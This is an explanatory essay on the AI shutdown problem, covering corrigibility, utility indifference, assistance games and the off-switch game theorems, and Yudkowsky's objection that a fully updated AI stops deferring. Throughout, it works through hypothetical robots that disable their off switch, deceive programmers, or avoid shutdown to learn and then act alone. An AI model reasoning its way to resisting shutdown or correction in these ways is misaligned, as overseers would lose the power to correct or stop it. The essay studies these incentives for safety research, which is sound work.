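# Assistance Games and Shutdown: Did the Critics Address the Real Proposal?

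## Background: the shutdown problem and machines that are unsure of their goal

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works towards a person's goals without knowing exactly what they are. In 2016 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used one to argue that such a machine has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person may know something about the goals that the machine does not. Critics replied that the machine loses this reason once it has learned all it can, and that a programming mistake can prevent it from ever having the reason. Some defenders answered that the critics had misread the proposal, and others said that nobody had offered the model as a design to build.

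Most of the work in this debate comes from two organisations in Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the university research group around the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI (2022) says it was founded in 2016 and aims for AI systems that people still control even when the systems match or exceed them at making decisions. Most of the critics belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit. By MIRI's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and within a few years it had turned to the problem of giving such AI the right values. It now calls for a halt to all AI development until someone solves that problem.

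### The shutdown problem

A rational machine is usually described as one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes each one. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses the term "standard model" of AI for the approach in which people fix the objective and the machine chooses actions to achieve it.

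Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, worth 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If the off switch works, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody presses it on the way, so the errand has an expected utility of 9.5. If the switch is disabled, the expected utility is 10. The robot therefore disables the switch, even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses Russell's phrase for this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The two camps agree on this point, and Yudkowsky (2016), on the critics' side, used the same errand to make it in *Shutdown problem*.

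The argument applies to changing a machine's goal as well as to switching it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers a machine that maximizes a utility function U when its programmers meant to give it another, U*. Even if the machine understands what they meant, a future in which it pursues U* scores badly according to U, so it has a reason to prevent the change and perhaps to deceive the programmers about which function it has.

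Soares and colleagues gave the name corrigible to a system that tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they set four minimum conditions:

1. The system at least puts up with the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
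4. It preserves the programmers' power to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The shutdown problem is a narrower version of this, with a single button. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, defines it as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Soares and colleagues tried to meet similar requirements by joining two utility functions, one for ordinary work and one that rewards shutting down after a press. The machine has a reason to keep people away from the button if that reward is too low, and a reason to get the button pressed if it is too high, if necessary by doing something alarming.

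Utility indifference, which their co-author Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2010, balances the two by compensating the machine at shutdown for whatever it expected to gain by carrying on. But the machine won't give up anything, however small, to make sure that other machines it builds obey the button too. It also plans as if the button will never be pressed. In one of their examples, the machine gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. Building an arm that presses the button on tails raises this to 10, because the machine ignores the cases where the button is pressed and counts only heads. They left the shutdown problem open.

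"Corrigibility" also briefly considers, and dismisses, a machine that is unsure of its own utility function. In its example, a machine must maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The machine would find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is unsure only about which drug works best and is certain that it should maximize satisfaction. The paper came out more than a year before the Berkeley model, so it can't be a reading or misreading of that model, but later criticism makes much the same argument.

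### Learning what somebody wants

Both sides represent uncertainty about a goal by spreading probability over several candidate goals. A robot's starting probabilities are its prior. Before breakfast, for example, it might assign a probability of 50 per cent to Anna wanting coffee and 50 per cent to her wanting tea. The robot revises these probabilities by Bayesian updating: it multiplies the probability of each candidate by how likely the new evidence would be if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If Anna takes down the large mug 80 per cent of the time when she wants coffee and 20 per cent when she wants tea, seeing her take it down raises the robot's probability for coffee from 50 to 80 per cent. The revised probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation.

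The figures for the mug are the robot's human model, its assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants. With different figures, the robot would have learned something else from the same mug.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses such assumptions to infer goals from behaviour. It represents the goals as a reward function, which scores what happens at each step. For example, a program that watches someone grind beans every morning infers that coffee scores highly with that person. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later*, Lawrence Chan, who interned at CHAI in 2017, describes a naive plan to collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer the reward function behind it, and train an AI to maximize that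 function. People in the field discussed the plan at the time and knew that it had problems.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a robot that learns a person's reward function should not adopt it as its own. If the person wants coffee, the robot should not seek coffee for itself. In an interview with Filan (2021), the paper's lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gave the example of a robot that naively copies someone's morning routine and washes its own face, when it should be making the coffee while the person washes theirs. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize reward for the human.

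The other, more fundamental problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently and as if alone. But someone who knows a robot is watching may do better to slow down, explain, and show it where the spare beans are.

### The assistance game

Their answer was to make the person a player. The 2016 definition describes a game between a human and a robot with these parts:

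- S, the possible states of the world. Both players see the current state s.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot. Each player sees what the other does.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible goals. One of them, θ, is the human's actual goal, and only the human sees it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which depends on θ and goes to both players alike.
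- P₀, the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and θ. Both players know it, and it gives the robot its prior.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is a rule that tells a player what to do, given everything that player has seen so far. An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total of discounted reward:

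E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. They add that in practice a robot can't assume the person will play their half of the pair, so finding the pair is not the same as solving the game in practice. They also proved that some optimal pair depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to store anything else about the past.

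The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the definition requires neither. An example from the same paper shows how. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts out considering every value of θ equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on the first move, the human gains 4.1 on the second.

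The definition also assumes that the human knows θ exactly, that θ never changes, and that the robot's prior is the distribution θ is drawn from. The last assumption comes up repeatedly in the later arguments about shutdown.

In 2016 the Berkeley group called the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, the method it was meant to improve on. The name has since changed to "assistance game," which describes the situation instead, and Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, treat CIRL as the earlier name. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea back to the "hidden-goal MDPs" of Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014, though that model treats the human as part of the robot's surroundings and so leaves out any incentive for the human to teach the robot. In the interview with Filan,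 Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games. Researchers still use the framework. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), with Russell among the co-authors, study a version in which the two players interact repeatedly in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

### When the model is wrong

Bayesian updating only moves probability among the goals that the prior already includes. Suppose a cleaning robot's prior allows only for an owner who wants the floors done quickly or one who wants them done thoroughly, but the owner wants silence because a baby is asleep. When the owner waves and then reaches for the off switch, the robot considers only which of those two goals better explains the behavior. It can't learn that the owner wants silence, because its prior gave that goal a probability of zero and no evidence can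 raise it.

Misspecification is an error in the robot's prior, human model or reward model that puts the truth outside what the robot can learn. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot with the wrong prior or reward function ends up with the wrong posterior, and that more evidence won't bring it to the true value.

An error in the robot's model of the human can do similar damage even when the goals the robot considers include the right one. In an example from Lazarski and Fisac, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, the person's best move for the wanted shape is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes the person builds as if alone therefore gives the side move a probability of 1 under the wanted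 shape and ½ under the other. If its prior probability for the wanted shape is b, its posterior after the side move is 2b / (1 + b). When b is below one third, the posterior is below one half, and the robot builds the wrong shape. Placing the block on top, the person's only other sensible move, also leads to the wrong shape. A robot that expected the person to choose moves partly to show which shape they wanted could have read the side move correctly.

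### The main texts

- **January 2015:** *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, which MIRI had first released in October 2014.
- **March 2016:** Yudkowsky's *Shutdown problem*, on the explainer site Arbital. Yudkowsky's page on fully updated deference, the objection that a robot which expects to finish learning has no lasting reason to defer, appeared on the same site.
- **June 2016:** *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell.
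- **November 2016:** *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four, with the theorem that gives an uncertain robot a reason to leave its switch alone.
- **May 2017:** *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues.
- **August 2017:** *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues.
- **September 2017:** Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, written with MIRI's support.
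- **2019:** Russell's book *Human Compatible*.
- **2020:** *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues.
- **Spring 2022:** Russell's *If We Succeed*.
- **2024:** Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*.
- **February 2025:** *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).
- **April 2025:** *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw and colleagues.

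## The case for assistance games: the off-switch game

In the interview with Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave two reasons for writing "The Off-Switch Game". The Berkeley group wanted to translate some ideas from "Corrigibility" into an assistance game. Russell had also been talking to AI researchers about existential risk, and the ability to turn a system off kept coming up. Some researchers held that a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to protect itself. So the authors were arguing mainly with people who saw no shutdown problem, rather than with MIRI.

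"The Off-Switch Game" makes the case for assistance games with a game small enough to solve by hand. It shows why a robot with a fixed goal disables its off switch, and what changes when the robot is unsure of the goal and treats the human's decision as evidence about it.

### The rules

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single round. The robot has one action in mind, a, which is worth U to the human. U can be negative. The human acts on the true value of U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

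- **Act (a).** The robot bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the switch, and does a. The result is worth U.
- **Wait (w(a)).** The robot tells the human that it would like to do a. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- **Switch itself off (s).** This is worth 0.

The payoff for shutdown is zero by convention, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than shutdown. As in any assistance game, both players try to maximize the same payoff.

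In the game, the robot chooses whether the human can use the switch. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the model is meant to measure a system's incentive to accept oversight, so it needs an option with no oversight.

Suppose a robot is clearing an attic and finds a box of old letters. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the owner sees them as clutter, in which case throwing them out is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that the owner treasures them, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. If the robot throws them out without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks, and the owner decides correctly, the letters go only if they are clutter, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by asking, even though it was fairly confident and would have thrown the letters out if there had been no one to ask.

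### Why a fixed reward is not enough

Asking is worthwhile because the owner's answer depends on how the owner feels about the letters. A switch that trips at random is unrelated to those feelings. If lightning shuts the robot down with probability q, leaving the switch in place is worth 4(1 − q), which is never more than the 4 the robot gets by acting. The coffee robot, with its 5 per cent chance of shutdown, was in the same position.

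In general, if the human's choice is independent of U, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and shutting down, so it can't exceed both. A robot that models the human this way therefore gains nothing by waiting. It disables the switch if it expects the action to be good and turns itself off if it expects the action to be bad. At best it is indifferent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to the indifference in Soares and colleagues' work.

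*The Off Switch*, a set of talk slides by Hadfield-Menell on MIRI's website, describes the same difficulty from the designer's side. A designer who gives the robot a fixed reward function has to decide in advance whether the robot should prefer to be on or off. If the reward favours staying on, the robot resists shutdown, and if it favours being off, the robot shuts itself down and does no work. But people install off switches because they don't know in advance which they will want.

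The slides consider three repairs and reject them all:

- The designer could penalize the robot for shutting itself down, but would then have to draw up a list of all the bad actions that need a penalty.
- The designer could make the robot believe that shutdown always comes at the right moment. If that is true, there was little need for a switch, and if it is false, the robot has a wrong model of the world.
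- The designer could make the robot indifferent to shutdown, as Soares and colleagues had proposed, but an indifferent robot has no reason to keep the switch working.

What the designer needs is a robot that values shutdown differently when the human is the one who chose it.

### Theorem 1: a rational human

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the robot's best alternative:

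Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

For the letters, this is 8 − 4 = 4. The same quantity can take another form, which is more useful in the proofs:

Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] )

The left-hand term is the robot's gain from waiting instead of acting at once, which is the harm the human prevents by pressing the switch minus any good the human blocks. The right-hand term is its gain from waiting instead of switching itself off. In the example, these are 4 and 8. The robot strictly prefers waiting only if both are positive. The slides call the first an incentive for corrigibility and the second an incentive for functionality, since a robot that always turned itself off would be safe but useless.

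A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives some probability to U being above 0 and some to U being below 0 (Theorem 1).

To prove this, we substitute the rational human's choices into the second formula. The human blocks only harmful actions, so the left-hand term becomes the probability that the action is harmful times its average harm. The human allows only actions that do no harm, so the right-hand term becomes the probability that the action is beneficial times its average benefit. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks harm and benefit are both possible.

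Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value for someone who can choose how to act on it. Here the information is whether U is positive or negative, and the robot benefits from it by letting the human choose.

Uncertainty alone would not have this effect. If a machine is unsure of its reward function and cannot learn more about it, it can replace the distribution of possible rewards with the average and behave exactly as before. The attic robot would treat throwing out the letters as worth 4, and would throw them out. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the robot must both be unsure how to value its actions and know that the person's behaviour reveals something about the value of those actions.

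The game makes the usual assumption that U is drawn from the robot's prior, but the theorem about the robot's incentive doesn't require it. The robot has a reason to wait as long as it trusts the human to choose rationally and considers both good and bad outcomes possible, even if its belief about the outcomes is wrong.

The theorem also holds for a very confident robot, though the incentive is small. If the robot is 99.9 per cent sure the letters are clutter, asking is still better than acting, but only by 0.02. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for normally distributed beliefs, it rose with the robot's uncertainty and fell to zero as the uncertainty disappeared. It also fell as the action's expected value moved away from zero in either direction, because a robot that expects an action to be very good or very bad has less to learn from asking.

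### Corollary 1: a robot that is certain

Now suppose the robot puts all its probability on one value of U. There is nothing left to average over, and the two terms in the second formula become −U(1 − π(U)) and Uπ(U). Taking the smaller one in each case gives:

- Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U is 0 or more
- Δ = Uπ(U) if U is below 0

Neither expression can be positive. If U is not 0, Δ reaches zero only when the human is sure to allow a good action or sure to block a bad one. This gives Corollary 1, which says that for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. Even then, the robot is only indifferent between waiting and doing what it would have done anyway.

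Hadfield-Menell and colleagues swapped these two cases in the June 2017 text and repeated the error in the version they published that August. As printed, the formula can never be negative, so a robot with no uncertainty would always be willing to wait. That contradicts the corollary, which is correct.

If a robot is certain what its owner wants, any expected mistake by the owner is enough to stop it from asking. If it is sure that the letters are clutter and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner will wrongly say no, asking lowers the expected value by 0.1 with no offsetting gain, so it doesn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who made the proposal, find this unsurprising. In their account, a robot that knows exactly what it is supposed to do and thinks the human might choose badly should take steps to prevent the bad choice. Anyone who wants a robot that never overrides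 its owner will find this passage alarming.

According to a footnote in the paper, a robot that knows the human's utility function still needs an off switch in general, because the human may know facts that the robot doesn't. A robot could know that its owner wants old letters thrown away but not know that there is a passport among them. In the game, not knowing about the passport has the same effect as not knowing what the owner wants, since both leave the robot unsure of U. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that there would be no need for an off switch if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty was truly gone.

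### When the human makes mistakes

Few people are rational in the sense of Theorem 1. Suppose that the owner of the letters gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the letters are clutter or treasures. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Acting without asking is still worth 4, so the robot stops asking when e is above one third. That leaves a good deal of room for error, but the room shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

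| Robot's probability that the letters are clutter | Δ if the owner never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

Whether the robot asks first depends on its estimate of its owner's error rate, not the actual rate. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is right and thinks its owner errs 5 per cent of the time will go ahead without asking, even if the owner never errs.

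Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard some refusals to defer as good behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler is unlikely to understand the problem or respond sensibly. They add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

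For a fuller treatment they assume a noisily rational human, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. Such a person allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic the person is. At β = 0 the person is rational, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin toss. With β = 5, the owner of the letters would wrongly refuse to let clutter go 12 per cent of the time but would let treasured letters go less than 2 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth about 7, well above the 4 from acting. The robot stops asking only when β reaches about 19, where the owner wrongly keeps clutter 37 per cent of the time and wrongly gives up treasures 26 per cent of the time.

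Theorem 2 gives a formula for Δ when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which is how quickly the chance of a go-ahead rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it as often but at random. The first term is what it gains because the human's decisions depend on U. This gain is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices follow U more closely.

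The proof uses a property of the normal distribution: for a suitable function f, E[Uf(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Applied to the second formula for Δ, it turns the two terms into

- −μE[1 − π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]
- μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

The first is the smaller when μ is 0 or more, and the second when μ is below 0. In each case the part with μ in it equals −|μ| Pr(C). (The proof sketch in the paper swaps these cases too, but the theorem it arrives at is right.)

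The robot's belief about the letters has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. For a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and a rational human, Δ is 4.53 − 1.48 = 3.05. Δ drops to 0.91 if the standard deviation is 6, and to 0.13 if it is 3. If the human tosses a coin instead, the first term is zero and the second is half of 4, so Δ is −2 and the robot acts without asking.

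The theorem also implies that the robot never strictly prefers to wait if the average slope is negative, meaning that on balance the human is more likely to block an action the better it is. For the noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β. It is small if β is large, because the human's decisions then depend little on U. It is also small if the human almost always gives the same answer, because the robot learns very little from an answer it can predict.

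Hadfield-Menell also considers a person who misjudges their own preferences in the same way every time. Theorem 2 covers this case. In the example with a standard deviation of 12, a human who refuses every action worth less than 10 blocks many good ones, but Δ is still 1.46. Hadfield-Menell concludes in the slides that a robot's uncertainty has to grow with the human's errors for the robot to remain deferential.

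The formula depends on a normal distribution, and the noisily rational human is, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, a very simple model of how people go wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* calls both assumptions unrealistic. The general formula for Δ doesn't depend on either, and the attic example, with its two possible values, shows the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty about the action and its uncertainty about the human.

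Filan raised a different worry, about what he called the robot's "calculated deference". When someone reaches for the switch, the robot weighs how informative that is against how sure it is of its plan. This seemed brittle to him, since the robot might be wrong about what he wants, and some mistakes can't be undone. He would have preferred a robot that did as he asked even when it thought the idea was bad. Hadfield-Menell replied that the right approach depends on how well the designers have identified what matters to the decision. If they have done this well, he thought, calculated deference is better. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't wait for a passenger who has stopped paying attention and needs time to work out what is happening on the road. He wanted the robot to defer more generally, at least for a long initial period, if the designers have done this badly or can't tell.

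### The cost of too much uncertainty

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might be tempted to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea with a designer who programs a robot for a customer the designer has never met. The designer knows from market research how the value of the action varies among customers, and the customer gives the robot a noisy indication of their own view. The designer can make the robot less certain by programming it to believe this indication is noisier than it is.

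Making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait. But the robot produced the most value on average when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update, and it produced less as the designer added more uncertainty.

Suppose the evidence supports a 95 per cent probability that the letters are clutter, and the owner errs 20 per cent of the time. Throwing them out is worth 8.5 on average and asking is worth 7.4, so the robot should throw them out. A designer who wants a more deferential robot programs it to believe the probability is 80 per cent. The robot then calculates that asking is worth 5.6 and throwing them out is worth 4, so it asks. The owner keeps control of the decision but loses 1.1 on average, the difference between 8.5 and 7.4.

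The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot with a whole attic to clear has to choose what to propose, and if it discounts what the owner has told it, it will often choose wrong. The owner can veto a bad proposal, but the veto doesn't produce a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as AIs make more complex decisions. They advise designers to represent the uncertainty as accurately as they can, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

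This advice means a designer can't raise the robot's uncertainty to make it safer without making it less useful. If the robot is to be as useful as possible, the strength of its incentive to wait depends on how much it really has left to learn and on how reliable the human is.

### What the paper claims and concedes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw broad conclusions from a small game. They say their results show "very generally" that the robot has a positive incentive to leave its switch alone if the human isn't too irrational. They conclude that machines will be safer if designers leave them suitably unsure of their goals. They compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of situations with many people and many machines, long interactions, deception and even physical coercion. They suggest that, at the extreme, the two players could represent the human race and all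 AI systems together.

"The Off-Switch Game" is more careful about generality than this list suggests. It states a belief that its core insight, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, will "generalize beyond this simplification", and an expectation that its qualitative results will carry over, but it proves neither. The proofs cover one robot, one human, one proposed action and one decision, and the paper concludes by calling systems with uncertain goals a promising area for research. The talk slides set a more ambitious aim, to design incentives for artificial agents "with provable guarantees" about the ability to shut them down.

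*The Off-Switch Game* leaves out several complications, and describes their effect on the robot's incentives as an important question for future work. Disabling the switch might have a drawback, the robot might have more options, the human might be unsure what the robot is planning, or there might be a second human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) includes a proof that if each player sees only part of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

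The paper's conclusion also leaves sequential settings and model misspecification to future work. Hadfield-Menell soon returned to the first, working with Smitha Milli on a game with many rounds. Both gaps matter for shutdown, because a single-round game has no later rounds in which the robot knows more and needs the human less, and a robot with a correctly specified model can't be confidently wrong about what the human wants.

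In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" makes its most important concession when it says that, if there are other sources of information, the robot may have an incentive to "disable its off switch, learn that information, and then decide" whether to act. This passage is in both the June 2017 text and the published version, so it was public before Carey's criticism appeared that September. An earlier version of the paper ends instead with a plan to study whether the robot would have a reason to manipulate the human as its source of information, and with the expectation that the close link to the value of information would prevent incentives to mislead the human.

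In the attic example, suppose the robot could learn for certain how the owner feels about the letters by reading the owner's diary, which would reduce its payoff by c. If it disables the switch, reads the diary and then decides, its expected payoff is 8 − c. If it asks the owner, who errs with probability e, its expected payoff is 8 − 12e. If the owner never errs, reading the diary has no advantage over asking. If the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot does better to disable the switch whenever c is less than 1.2.

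## The objection that a robot which can finish learning will stop deferring

The robot that disables its switch to read the diary still aims to do what its owner wants, but it has found a better source of information than the owner's yes or no. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky bases a general objection on this possibility. If people know something about an AI's goal that the AI doesn't, he argues, the AI has a better option than accepting shutdown, as some hope it will. It can learn what they know and then act without them. Once it has learned all it can from the evidence, it is fully updated and has no further reason to defer.

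Yudkowsky's conclusion goes much further than what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with an uncertain goal resists shutdown in essentially the same way as one with a fixed goal.

### When shutdown looks best

Yudkowsky begins with the case for uncertainty. He imagines an AI that gives each of three possible goals a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. If one were, the AI could produce it without finding out which goal was right. The AI also believes that people are pursuing the right goal, whichever it is, and will do reasonably well at it if left alone.

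Suppose a town puts a robot in charge of a large marsh. The robot thinks the residents want to turn it into a forest, farmland or housing, and considers the three equally likely. Converting the whole marsh to the right use is worth 100, and a wrong use is worth nothing. Without the robot, the residents would pursue the right goal half as well, for a result worth 50. If the robot guesses, it has a one in three chance of being right, so guessing is worth 33 on average, the same as dividing the marsh equally among the three uses. If these are the only options, the robot should shut down and leave the marsh to the residents.

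In Yudkowsky's version, the AI leans towards the first goal and has begun to pursue it when it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the second and third now have a probability of one half each. It can carry on with the first goal, switch to the second or the third, aim for the best average of those two, or shut down.

Let U₂ and U₃ score outcomes by the second and third goals. Let m be the outcome the AI reaches if it aims for the best average, and let h₂ and h₃ be the outcomes that people reach by themselves when the second or the third goal is the right one. Aiming for the average is at least as good as the other three ways of carrying on, so shutdown is best whenever

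½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃)

On the left, the AI has to choose the same m in both cases because it doesn't know which goal is right. The people do know, so the outcome on the right changes with the goal. They can do better than the AI even if they are much less capable.

The more uses for the marsh the robot still considers possible, the less capable the residents need to be for shutdown to be the better choice. Once the robot has ruled out a forest, dividing the marsh between farms and houses is worth 50, so it should shut down only if the residents' own work would be worth more than that. With twenty equally likely uses, a guess would be worth only 5, and the robot should shut down even if the residents were a tenth as good at the job. Yudkowsky expects a realistic AI to have a very wide range of candidate goals, which favours shutdown.

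The condition can also fail. Yudkowsky points out that if the only candidate goals are to fill the universe with paperclips and to fill it with staples, an AI that makes half paperclips and half staples probably scores better on average than anything people would plausibly do.

### The option of learning first

Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about which goal is right, and only then pursues that goal. In the town, the robot could watch the residents and read the minutes of their meetings until it knew what they wanted. If the delay lowers the value by 1, this option is worth 99 whichever use is right.

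| Option | If they want a forest | If they want farmland | If they want housing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a forest now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Divide the marsh in three | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Shut down | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The residents' one advantage was that they knew what they wanted. A robot that learns this first gains the same advantage, so the comparison depends on skill and on how much value is lost to learning. If learning loses c and the residents' own work is worth h, the robot prefers to stay on whenever 100 − c is greater than h. In the example, shutdown is the better choice only if learning loses more than 50. A more capable AI is likely to lose less value to learning and to outdo people by more, so its preference for staying on grows with its abilities.

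This doesn't contradict the first theorem of "The Off-Switch Game", in which a rational human presses the switch only when shutdown is better. If the residents were rational in that sense, the robot could leave the switch alone while it learned and lose nothing. But the people in Yudkowsky's example know only which goal is right, and they may misjudge how well the AI will serve it. If the robot assigns a 10 per cent chance to the residents switching it off and getting 50 instead of 99, blocking the switch raises the expected value by 4.9.

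One reader of the Arbital page thought it undervalued shutdown, because people who switch off an AI would very probably then use other AI systems, perhaps a repaired version of the same one. If the town could restart a corrected robot and get a result worth 98, the robot would gain only 1 by staying on, and a struggle over the switch might well destroy more value than that. The reader admitted that the robot then has to judge whether its successor will do the job better, which is itself a hard problem.

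### Resisting before it has learned anything

Yudkowsky argues that the robot would resist shutdown from the start, even while it was still learning, so its designers could not rely on that period to find their mistakes. The 99 in the table is the robot's estimate today, when it still considers all three uses equally likely, and it can get the 99 only if it is still running when it finishes learning.

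The robot can predict that it will want to stay in charge of the marsh, even though it can't predict whether it will come to favour a forest, farmland or housing, because it will want to stay in charge in all three cases. This doesn't break the rule of Bayesian reasoning that someone who updates correctly can't expect new evidence to push a probability in a particular direction. The rule holds because anyone who expected that would already have changed the probability.

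Yudkowsky uses the rule as a premise. He argues that if people can foresee that an AI will end up wanting to run things without them, then a sufficiently advanced AI can foresee it too, and will behave as if it had already finished learning. He adds that an AI would need only the reasoning ability of a very able human to do this, and perhaps less.

Unlike a robot with a fixed goal, the uncertain robot would still have a reason to ask questions and to put off draining the marsh until it knows more. Yudkowsky expects this kind of caution from an AI that knows the world is fragile and that another month of learning would improve its decisions. Someone who saw only this behavior might mistake the robot for a deferential one, because its response to shutdown shows only when somebody tries to switch it off.

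### Why hiding the answer does not help

A designer could try to remove the sixth option by making the AI believe it can't find out which goal is right. Yudkowsky considers several ways to do this and argues that each one also removes the AI's reason to defer.

The AI was willing to be shut down because it believed that people act differently depending on which goal is right. An AI that believes this also believes it can learn the goal by watching them.

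The designer could instead have the AI believe that people behave the same way whichever goal is right. But then people are doing something that serves all the remaining goals about equally, and a more capable AI can probably do the same thing better. Suppose the residents would divide the marsh in three no matter what they wanted. They are half as efficient as the robot, so this is worth about 17, whereas the robot can get 33 by dividing the marsh itself.

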